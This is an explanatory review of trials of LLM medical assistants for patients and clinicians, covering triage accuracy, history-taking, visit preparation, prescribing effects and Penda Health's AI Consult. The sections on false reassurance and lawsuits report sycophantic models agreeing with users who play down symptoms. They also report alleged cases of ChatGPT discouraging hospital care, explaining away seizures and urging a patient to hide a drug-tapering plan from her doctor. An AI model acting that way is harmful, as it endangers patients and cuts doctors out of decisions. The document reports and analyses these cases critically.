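In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios. In one scenario, a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

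The Oxford team randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any method they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the NHS's. Each group produced 600 answers. The team also gave the models the full scenarios and asked them the same questions directly.

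| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People using their own sources | Higher than with a model (1.76 times the odds) | No significant difference |

The fall from 95% to under 35% concerns naming conditions. Choosing where to go for care matters more for safety, and the models were right about that only 56.3% of the time even when given the whole scenario. Many people would therefore still have received the wrong advice if communication had been perfect. All four groups, including the control group, tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

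The team collected its data between August and October 2024, so the models are now old. The participants received £2.25 to play a role, without a patient's pain or fear. It isn't obvious which way this biases the results. Real patients can answer questions that the scenario doesn't cover, but they don't have a tidy description to copy from. The trial's funders included public research bodies, a foundation and Prolific, the company that recruited the participants. None of them makes health assistants.

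### Where the information was lost

The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, compared with more than 90% of the time when they had the full scenario. The rate was lower in conversations largely because the models didn't receive all the facts. Users then named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, so roughly half of the models' correct suggestions were missing from those answers.

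The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One user whose scenario described gallstones never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

Two other users described symptoms of a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that user to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as an example of inconsistency between similar messages, but the second user had also left out an important warning sign, the sudden onset. Still, GPT-4o could have asked about the onset, and the three symptoms both users mentioned were already worrying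 enough to need urgent care.

The models made other mistakes that had little to do with missing facts. In two conversations, they focused on a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. In another two, they started with a correct answer and added wrong ones as the user gave more details. In one conversation, a model gave both part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number, although the participants were in the UK.

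Once the models had replied, users' main difficulty was choosing among the suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users' final answers listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so users did little better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. Some had also limited what the model could tell them by asking narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. At least one person trusted the answer because "the AI seemed pretty confident".

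A few users noticed a mistake and steered the model back to the right answer. Assistants can be made safer without every patient doing this, but their replies must state clearly which possibility matters most and what to do about it.

### Do newer models ask for what they need?

Newer models still give worse advice to patients who volunteer less. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 models with simulated patients. Scores were higher when the patient was more forthcoming, by 11.6 points for GPT-6 Sol, 11.3 for Luna and 9.5 for Astra. In one case, a patient with changing eyesight asked to focus on what to do next. GPT-6 Sol did so, and the conversation ended before the patient had mentioned changes in their close-up vision. When a more forthcoming patient supplied such details, the model used them to improve its recommendation.

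*MedRoundsQA* (2026) examined 943 simulated consultations in which GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat or Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the right diagnosis. In 30% of them, the model never asked the few questions that human reviewers considered decisive, such as whether a patient with possible heart failure gets breathless when lying flat. In another 40%, the model already had enough information but hedged or gave only general advice about tests.

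Simulated patients are an imperfect substitute for real ones. When Bean's team replaced its participants with a language model, the simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, well above the human rate. Their scores on individual scenarios were also poor predictors of which scenarios people would find difficult. The gap in the GPT-6 results could therefore be larger or smaller with real patients.

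Doctors deal with incomplete accounts by taking a history, asking systematically about symptoms and past illness. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 of them, the doctor's diagnosis from the referral letter and history alone matched the one finally accepted. An assistant that could take a history well might recover much of what patients leave out.

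### When the assistant leads the interview

Google's *SymptomAI* study (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 US Fitbit users to discuss real symptoms with one of five versions of an assistant built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead, much as an ordinary chatbot does. Two asked the standard questions medical students learn, one with fixed wording and the other with flexible wording. The last two chose their own questions, and one updated its list of possible diagnoses after every message.

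The researchers asked participants to report any diagnosis they received from a doctor or other provider, then checked whether it was among the assistant's top five diagnoses. All four versions that asked follow-up questions did significantly better than the user-led version. The two with standard questions were right 77.5% of the time, and the two that chose their own were right 72.1% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

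The size of the benefit is less clear. The paper describes accuracy as 27.57% higher on average with follow-up questions, without specifying whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. The user-led version was right about 59% of the time if the increase is relative, and about 47% if it is in percentage points. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of whether the user-led version was instructed to produce a list of diagnoses. If it wasn't, some of the gap may reflect a less complete final answer rather than a worse interview.

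Only 1,228 participants (9%) reported a usable diagnosis, and clinicians reviewed 517 of their conversations. Some participants already had their diagnosis when they spoke to the assistant, and someone who has lived with an illness for years may know which symptoms to mention. Accuracy could be lower among people who don't know what is wrong.

Patients also may not answer the questions an assistant asks. One participant began with "Fatigue". The assistant asked how long it had lasted, whether it was constant, how severe it was and whether there were other symptoms. The participant replied "Headache", and the assistant asked five more questions. The participant later reported having Hashimoto's disease, which damages the thyroid, but reviewers judged that the conversation contained too little information to support that diagnosis. Asking one question at a time might have worked better.

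Breda and colleagues also gave the finished conversations to newer Gemini models, which improved the diagnoses only slightly. This suggests that missing information limited accuracy more than the model's reasoning did. A newer model might have conducted a better interview, but the researchers couldn't test that with finished conversations.

In the study's comparison with doctors, two doctors wrote their own lists of diagnoses after reading each conversation, and a third ranked all the lists without knowing who had written them. In Google's summary of the study, also called *SymptomAI*, Breda and Sunshine (2026) report that the assistant's list came first 53.3% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. But they acknowledge that the doctors could only read the transcripts and might have asked different questions. The result shows that the assistant is good at interpreting a conversation,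 but not whether it interviews patients better than a doctor would. All the researchers worked at Google, which offers its own health assistant.

### Preparing for a doctor's visit

An assistant can help patients prepare for a visit rather than suggest a diagnosis. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 802 US adults who used Google's health app. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the trial.

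The team compared an ordinary chatbot with one that followed a set procedure: it asked about the patient's situation, explained what to expect at the visit, provided health information and suggested questions for the doctor. The structured chatbot came in standard and concise versions, which gave similar results. Both chatbots ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and produced a summary for the patient.

| Share giving a positive rating | Ordinary chatbot | Structured assistant |
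| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients: felt prepared | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| Patients: knew what to ask | 67.1% | 81.4% |
| Patients: satisfied with the tool | 62.0% | 74.0% |
| Clinicians: every step comprehensive | 50.6% | 67.2% |
| Clinicians: every step medically safe | 96.4% | 93.7% |

All the differences except the one in safety were statistically significant, so the same model can be considerably more useful when its maker gives it a procedure to follow.

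Patients' ratings did not correlate significantly with clinicians' ratings of the same conversations, so a company that relied on user satisfaction could miss bad medical advice. The two kinds of rating may still be related. The researchers tested only for at least a moderate correlation (above 0.3, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and clinicians rated nearly all the conversations highly for safety, which left little variation for patients' ratings to correlate with.

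Clinicians reviewed only conversations that reached the end of the preparation, and 42% of conversations did not. If patients gave up because the assistant was repetitive or unhelpful, the clinicians' ratings are too favourable. The trial also had no group that prepared without AI, so it can't show whether either chatbot was better than writing a list of questions on paper.

There is little evidence about the visits themselves. Of the 95 survey responses the team received two weeks later, only 59 came from people who had since seen a clinician. Among these people, 71.7% of those who had used the structured assistant had raised the topics they prepared, compared with 69.2% of those who had used the ordinary chatbot. Only 13 people were in the chatbot group, so the comparison is very weak evidence.

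### Taking the chatbot's advice to the doctor

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, that measured what happened at the appointment. The researchers randomly offered a chatbot to half of the patients who booked online with 117 of the hospital's doctors. An unnamed startup supplied the chatbot, which was built on a general-purpose language model. Patients received a link when they booked, typically a day before the visit. The main analysis covered 11,666 visits in June and early July 2025.

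Offering the chatbot reduced the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%. It raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from about 23%. Total spending did not change significantly.

Patients used the chatbot before only 17.1% of the visits for which the hospital offered it. The researchers could not compare users with non-users directly, because users were more likely to be young, male, employed and visiting for the first time, and such patients might receive different treatment anyway. The figures of 4.6 and 2.7 points are therefore intention-to-treat estimates, which compare everyone who was offered the chatbot, whether or not they used it, with everyone who was not. This keeps the groups comparable, but it dilutes the measured effect because most patients who were offered the chatbot never opened it.

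The researchers also estimated the effect on users alone. If the offer made no difference to patients who ignored it, the whole 4.6-point drop must come from the 17.1% who used the chatbot. Dividing 4.6 by 0.171 gives a drop of about 27 points among users, and the same calculation gives a rise of about 16 points in testing. These larger figures apply only to the kind of patient who chooses to use the chatbot, so a hospital deciding whether to offer it should expect something like the smaller figures for all patients offered it, unless many more of its patients use it.

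A 27-point drop is surprisingly large for conversations that averaged only about 1.2 exchanges. Dividing by 0.171 also multiplies any chance error in the original estimate by almost six, so the true effect on users could be much smaller.

The direction of the effect, less prescribing and more testing, is easier to explain because it matches the chatbot's advice. The chatbot included a warning 87.6% of the time when it mentioned antibiotics and 90.8% of the time when it mentioned traditional Chinese medicine. When it mentioned tests, it recommended them without a warning 94.5% of the time. It usually raised these subjects itself. Both changes occurred mainly among doctors who said they welcomed what patients had learned elsewhere.

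Chen and colleagues attribute this pattern to developers' fear of legal liability, since a company is more likely to be sued over a harmful drug than over an unnecessary test. A more innocent explanation is that it is sensible to warn people not to medicate themselves the day before they see a doctor. But when the researchers sent the same patients' messages to six well-known models, the share of medicine mentions that were recommendations without a warning ranged from 10% to 56%. Medical evidence alone can't explain such a wide range, so developers' choices probably matter.

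It is unknown whether patients benefited. Doctors in China often overprescribe antibiotics, so some of the reduction was probably good, but some patients may have gone without a drug they needed. Patients offered the chatbot were 1.2 points less likely to return within two weeks, but that result was only marginally significant, and patients may have stayed away because they felt better or because they had lost faith in the hospital.

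The chatbot may also have strained patients' relationships with their doctors. In a survey after the visit, 84.5% of patients offered the chatbot intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with about 90% of the others. Slightly fewer were very satisfied (83.3% against about 86%), though this difference was not statistically significant. Only 13% of patients answered the survey, and those offered the chatbot were less likely to respond. However, hospital records showed no meaningful difference in how many patients bought their medicines or completed their tests.

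Patients had a better experience with a different design in another Chinese trial, which involved 2,069 patients. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a chatbot called PreA took the patient's history and sent a report to the specialist. Consultations were 28.7% shorter than without the chatbot, and patients rated ease of communication higher (3.99 compared with 3.44). One likely reason is that PreA gave the doctor useful information, while the Sichuan chatbot gave the patient a second opinion that the doctor hadn't seen.

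### Why the results differ

| Trial | Participants | Model | Compared with | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oxford | 1,298 UK adults playing patients | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | People's usual sources | No better at choosing care, worse at naming conditions |
| SymptomAI | 13,917 US Fitbit users with their own symptoms | Gemini 2.0 Flash | A user-led chatbot | Follow-up questions improved diagnosis |
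| Visit preparation | 802 US adults planning a visit | Gemini 2.5 Flash | An ordinary chatbot | Patients felt better prepared |
| Sichuan hospital | Patients at 11,666 visits | A startup's chatbot | No chatbot | Fewer prescriptions, more tests |

The two Google trials look more encouraging partly because they compared one AI assistant with another. They show that a well-designed assistant beats a basic one, which is compatible with Oxford's finding that basic chatbots were no better than a search engine.

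The Oxford and SymptomAI results are also closer than they look. SymptomAI's score depended on what the assistant wrote, so a correct suggestion counted even if the user misunderstood or ignored it. The nearest equivalent in the Oxford trial is how often the model mentioned a relevant condition, which it did in 66% to 73% of conversations. SymptomAI's top five suggestions included the reported diagnosis for 72.6% of the 1,228 users who had one. The scoring methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but there is little sign that SymptomAI was better than the Oxford models at suggesting the right condition. Its users might also have struggled to pick the right diagnosis from a list of five.

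The Sichuan trial measured something different, because a doctor made the final decision. A chatbot can change that decision without improving the patient's understanding, and a good doctor can correct a patient whom the chatbot has misled. Visits in Sichuan lasted about nine minutes and patients booked directly with specialists, so the trial's results may not carry over to countries where consultations are longer or where patients see a family doctor first.

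None of the four trials tested whether giving the assistant the patient's record would help. A record could reduce the first loss seen in Oxford, because the invented patient with high potassium would no longer need to know that her blood test was relevant to her tiredness. It would help much less with the second, because if the assistant listed her potassium as one of five possible causes, she would still have to recognise that it was the urgent one.

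## How does false reassurance arise, and what harm has been reported?

An assistant can falsely reassure someone without writing anything untrue. It may agree with a user who plays down their symptoms, treat the absence of alarming findings as a sign of health, sound too certain, or give a correct warning too late or too gently. Several lawsuits allege that ChatGPT's medical advice led to serious illness or death. These cases suggest how such harm could happen, but we can't tell from them how often it does.

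### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a particular problem in medicine because frightened people often hope to hear that nothing is wrong, and may phrase their questions accordingly. In the Oxford trial, some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. Answering "yes" may be true, but it leaves out other possible causes.

Reassuring remarks affect some models more than others. In the Macquarie University triage experiment, such a remark usually kept Claude Opus 4.6 from sending a patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis to the emergency department, but it never changed GPT-5.2's advice. One case is too little to rank the models, but the difference suggests that developers can build a model that resists such remarks. In the Mount Sinai study, reassuring remarks changed ChatGPT Health's advice in both directions.

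They can also make a model more sycophantic by accident. In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had decided the model was too agreeable and flattering, according to Gizmodo. That August, OpenAI said it had made significant progress on sycophancy with its new model, GPT-5, compared with GPT-4o (Fortune, 2025). The claim was about conversations in general, not medical advice. Any improvement would not have reached people who stayed with GPT-4o, which remained available in ChatGPT until February 2026. Two of the lawsuits described below concern GPT-4o.

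KFF Health News' *An AI Assistant Can Interpret Those Lab Results for You* describes a small study of patients' questions about a clinical note. Chatbots were more accurate when the user told them to act as a clinician and asked one question at a time. A worried patient is unlikely to know to do this, and better accuracy on a clinical note doesn't show that a chatbot will contradict someone who wants to be told they are fine.

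### When nothing alarming turns up

A patient told "There is nothing alarming in these results" may conclude that nothing is wrong with them, but that follows only if the results would have revealed the problem. The invented patient with a potassium of 6.2 could still have a normal blood count and thyroid test. Models sometimes make the same mistake, as when ChatGPT Health treated normal potassium and kidney results as reassuring in a patient with ketoacidosis.

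It can be hard to tell from the outside whether reassurance was false. KFF Health News reported on Judith Miller, a 76-year-old from Milwaukee whose routine blood test showed raised carbon dioxide and a low anion gap, which laboratories calculate from the salts in the blood. Her doctor had told her the tests were fine overall. She wrote back to ask about the two abnormal figures and, while she waited, gave the results to Claude. It reported nothing alarming, so she wasn't anxious. After four weeks and a couple of follow-up messages, the doctor ordered a repeat test and an additional one that Miller had suggested, and the results were normal.

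Claude's reading was probably sound. The two abnormal results may have had a single cause, because laboratories usually calculate the anion gap by subtracting chloride and carbon dioxide from sodium, so a high carbon dioxide reading lowers the gap. But a low anion gap is occasionally a sign of myeloma, a blood cancer. If Miller had had myeloma, she might have had the same conversation and felt just as relieved. Her good outcome is therefore weak evidence that the advice was good. The quality of the advice depends on whether Claude explained what the results couldn't rule out and encouraged her to keep asking her doctor, but KFF Health News does not reproduce its reply.

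Miller kept asking. Feeling reassured is harmful mainly when it leads people to stop seeking care they need, so a survey of how reassured people feel would not show who is in danger.

Counting correct answers can mislead too. Suppose 1,000 people ask about a worrying result and 20 of them have a serious illness. The assistant recognises 12 of the 20 and raises no false alarms. It reassures the other 988 people and is right about 980 of them (99.2%), so nearly everyone who used it would have a story like Miller's. But it has falsely reassured eight of the 20 people who needed a warning (40%).

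### Sounding too certain

The psychiatric triage test showed that an assistant's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its advice is safe. Many people know that chatbots make mistakes but don't expect the mistakes to sound plausible. One participant in an experiment on warnings, described below, wrote of AI's errors, "I did not know how convincingly it could be presented as facts".

Misplaced certainty can also frighten people. *Catch the Patient, Not the AI* (He, 2026) studied 337 discussions on a Chinese forum for people affected by lymphoma, another blood cancer. About one in six of the members who brought AI into a discussion felt overwhelmed by what it had told them. One posted an urgent request for help after a chatbot gave an alarming interpretation of medical reports. Other members checked the reports and reassured the poster, but only one suggested the AI might have misread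 them. Members more often tried to reduce the false certainty of an AI answer than to check its facts.

The forum can't show whether false alarms are more common than false reassurance. People who were wrongly reassured by a chatbot have little reason to post an urgent question, so a forum like this will mostly attract people who are still worried.

### Late warnings and general disclaimers

A correct warning is of little use if the patient doesn't reach it or doesn't realise it is urgent. In the triage tests, some replies left their questions until the end, and others made escalation depend on something the patient had to check.

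Patients can judge whether an assistant's summary of a report is clear, but usually not whether it understates something important. KFF Health News reports that Colorado researchers had ChatGPT summarise 30 radiology reports and asked four patients about the summaries. In 108 of the 118 valid responses, the patients said the summary had clarified the report. But ChatGPT sometimes gave findings too much or too little emphasis.

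Many products also carry a general disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes". Because it appears under every answer, it doesn't help readers decide which ones to doubt. At best, it makes them more careful about all of them.

In an experiment published in November 2026, more detailed warnings reduced trust. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, randomly divided 500 US adults into five groups. Everyone saw the same five sample health conversations before answering the final questions. One group of 116 people saw only the general disclaimer, below the conversations. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each describing a risk of language models with an example of a poor health answer and an explanation of what was wrong with it. The cards covered either general risks or risks specific to health, with or without an explanation of how the models work.

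| Average score (1 to 5) | General disclaimer only | Risk cards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in AI for health information | 3.13 | 2.73 |
| Confidence in deciding when to use AI | 3.97 | 3.85 |

The fall in trust was statistically significant, but the difference in confidence was not. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks, while explaining how the models work made no significant difference. The cards also weakened people's preference for AI over ordinary web search for medical questions, but not for emotional companionship.

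The experiment can't show whether a general disclaimer is better than none, because every group received a warning. It does suggest that people who see only the disclaimer trust AI more than they would if they knew more about its risks.

Lower trust isn't necessarily an improvement, because someone who distrusts every answer may ignore correct advice to go to hospital. Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether people became better at rejecting bad answers and accepting good ones. Many participants wrote that they would check important information, but they rarely explained what they would check or how.

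The cards' effect also depended on how much people knew about AI, as measured by a two-question test. Among those who saw only the disclaimer, the lowest scorers trusted AI the most and felt surest about when to use it. The cards reduced trust most among low scorers, but increased confidence only among high scorers. These findings come from ten exploratory comparisons, some of which could look significant by chance. The confidence result remains significant after the usual correction for ten comparisons, but the trust result does not. One of the six researchers serves on OpenAI's expert council on well-being.

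Zhou and colleagues suggest linking each warning to an action, such as consulting a professional about a particular kind of question. For the invented patient, opening the reply with "a potassium of 6.2 needs a call to a doctor today" would be far more useful than a reminder that AI can make mistakes.

### What the lawsuits allege

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on July 22, 2026. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, he alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before he had a life-threatening pulmonary embolism (blood clots blocking the lungs' arteries). Winters says that for six weeks the chatbot attributed his symptoms to something else. Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking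 Medical Care*, a press release from one of the groups representing him, also alleges that GPT-4o appealed to his faith and suggested hospital care was unnecessary or even harmful.

Winters wants damages and a halt to ChatGPT Health until independent auditors judge it safe, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care. The company also argued that treating chatbots as the whole explanation for people's medical decisions oversimplifies the issue.

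In the second case, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old Seattle woman with epilepsy, sued OpenAI and Altman on October 27. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) summarises the complaint. Wan took 400 mg of lamotrigine a day to prevent seizures. She worried that it affected her speech, and she wanted to be more fluent in job interviews after learning that she was losing her job. On January 16, GPT-4o allegedly began a plan to reduce her dose to zero in about 25 days.

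According to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026), she had seizures and other symptoms as the dose fell, and ChatGPT allegedly described them as part of recovery. Her parents also allege that it advised her not to tell her doctor about the plan before an appointment on January 29, and praised her for declining a blood test that would have measured the drug. She died on or about February 12. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

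The drug's US label generally calls for reducing the dose in stages over at least two weeks, so the planned 25 days was within that guidance, although the family alleges that ChatGPT later sped up the reductions. The more serious allegations are that it helped her stop the drug without medical supervision, explained away her seizures and encouraged her to hide the plan. If these are true, ChatGPT also undermined the usual safeguard of sending the user to a doctor, because her doctor could not object to a plan they did not know about.

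Beyond the family's allegations, The New York Times reported from the chat logs that Wan had asked ChatGPT at least 158 times about concerns with reducing the drug, according to WPXI. ChatGPT occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but most of the time it didn't. A test that used only one message could have drawn one of the good answers by chance. Wan averaged more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026). In August 2025, OpenAI promised to strengthen its safeguards for long conversations.

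An OpenAI spokesman called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT that was no longer available. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, the day after Wan's reported death. The company's response is relevant to the risk today, but GPT-4o was still available the whole time she was reducing her dose.

OpenAI gave a similar answer to a suit filed in May over a man's fatal overdose. His mother alleges that ChatGPT gave him false information and ignored the growing risk he faced, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. OpenAI said that he had used an earlier version and that the company had continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses in sensitive and acute situations.

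### What individual cases can show

A well-documented case can reveal a failure that testers hadn't considered, such as an assistant helping a patient hide a plan from a doctor, but it is much weaker evidence that the assistant caused the harm. Wan's blood contained 0.64 micrograms of lamotrigine per millilitre, below the laboratory range of 3 to 14, which supports the claim that she had cut her dose. The blood level can't show whether she would have done so without ChatGPT. Sudden death also occurs in people with epilepsy who take their medicine as prescribed, although uncontrolled seizures increase the risk.

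Lawsuits can't provide a rate of harm either, because a rate requires knowing how many people were harmed and how many asked for advice. About a third of American adults ask AI health questions, so even a very low rate could mean many injuries. Most would probably never reach a court, because a patient whose cancer was diagnosed three months late may not connect the delay with a chatbot's answer, and lawyers have reason to choose cases with severe injuries and clear records.

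Successes are even harder to count, since someone who reached hospital in time has no reason to sue. In the Oxford trial, GPT-4o told one participant describing a simulated bleed around the brain to seek emergency care and told another to lie down. Had they been real patients, the first case might have been reported as AI saving a life and the second might have led to a lawsuit, but neither would show which outcome is more common. To measure that, researchers would have to follow a defined group of users, including those who felt reassured and never complained.

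## Do clinicians give better care with an assistant?

Clinicians who use an AI assistant write better notes and treatment plans, according to doctors who review their work, but it is much less clear that their patients do better. The best evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. A randomised trial there found no significant difference in how often treatment failed with and without the assistant.

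Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a team that may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to consult.

### How AI Consult works

Penda's assistant, AI Consult, checks the clinician's notes during the visit. Whenever the clinician finishes a section, such as the history, diagnosis or prescriptions, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, without the patient's name. It also sends a summary of Kenyan guidelines and Penda's own procedures. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

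| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell, which the clinician can open or ignore |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing |

The clinician can then change the plan or leave it as it is.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a patient with tonsillitis whose blood test also showed anaemia. The clinician had recorded only the tonsillitis, but added anaemia to the diagnoses after AI Consult flagged it. Njeri told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She got a yellow alert to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect that she believes she would otherwise have missed.

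AI Consult uses what the clinician enters and the guidelines in its instructions, so the Penda results may not apply to assistants that search years of records or the medical literature.

### Getting clinicians to use it

Clinicians had to click a button to get advice from the first version, launched in February 2024. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that they used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct suggestions. Penda rebuilt it to run automatically, but needed several attempts to get the timing right. At first, the new version checked the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early test versions also raised too many red alerts about gaps in the history.

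These changes were not enough to reduce the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert. In the first month it was 35–40%, both among clinicians who could see the alerts and in a comparison group for whom Penda ran the tool silently. Penda then asked respected colleagues to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually and told them how they compared with their peers. The share fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% in the comparison group.

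Use may fade without that kind of effort. In a hospital emergency department, clinicians' use of another assistant declined steadily over four weeks, according to a summary of *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system*.

### Fewer errors, according to reviewers

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, but their two groups add up to 39,579, probably because someone swapped two digits in one of the figures. Independent doctors graded the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

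The table covers the period after the coaching began. The error rates are approximate, calculated from the relative reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

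All four reductions were statistically significant. The tool prevented about one treatment error in every 14 visits, but reviewers still found treatment errors in about half the visits where clinicians had it. Even when the tool's last rating of the treatment was green, they found treatment errors in a third of visits.

Whether a visit contained an error was partly a matter of opinion. When two doctors graded the same visit, their agreement was only 0.22 to 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This disagreement shouldn't favour either group, because the doctors didn't know which clinicians had the tool. A more serious problem is that they saw only the notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who examined a child's breathing but didn't record it would look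 careless, so some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care.

Clinicians with the tool also spent longer on each visit (a median of 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.0 without it). OpenAI paid for the study, selected the reviewers and employed seven of the 18 authors.

Penda phoned patients eight days after the visit, but only about 39% answered. Of those, 3.8% of the patients whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. What patients do after a visit can also be a misleading measure of its quality. When reviewers judged that patients had received inappropriate medicine, 7.9% sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of other patients, perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

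### The randomised trial

The next study was designed to measure what happened to patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research.

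Researchers counted treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a late referral or death. They phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family doctors judged each possible failure without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. But after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77). The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives only the raw percentages, while NPR reports a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant.

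The result probably reversed because the two groups' patients were spread differently across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with a larger share of its patients there will look worse.

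| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 2 of 400 (0.5%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 32 of 1,400 (2.3%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool does better at each clinic but worse overall because most of its patients are at the clinic where failure is more common. Agweyu and colleagues' results fit this pattern, with the estimate favouring the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, but they do not explain the reversal.

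The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, but it doesn't show that the tool works. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher odds of failure. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 13% of the time. The raw difference is even weaker evidence, since it is only eight patients.

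### Better notes, similar prescriptions

A panel of Kenyan family doctors also reviewed 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. Again, the higher ratings may partly reflect better writing, because clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into their notes.

Measures that depend less on wording changed little. Among patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it. Incorrect malaria prescriptions, new diagnoses of high blood pressure and referrals of malnourished children also did not differ significantly, although some of these groups were small. But spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the four cents it cost to run the model.

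The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* found harmful advice in 7.8% of visits with a 2024 version of the tool, but the figures are not directly comparable. Clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of the red alerts, partly followed 57.3% and ignored the rest. The panel considered their response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. This review covered only red alerts, so it can't show how often the tool gave a green tick to a dangerous plan.

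### Why patients may not have done better

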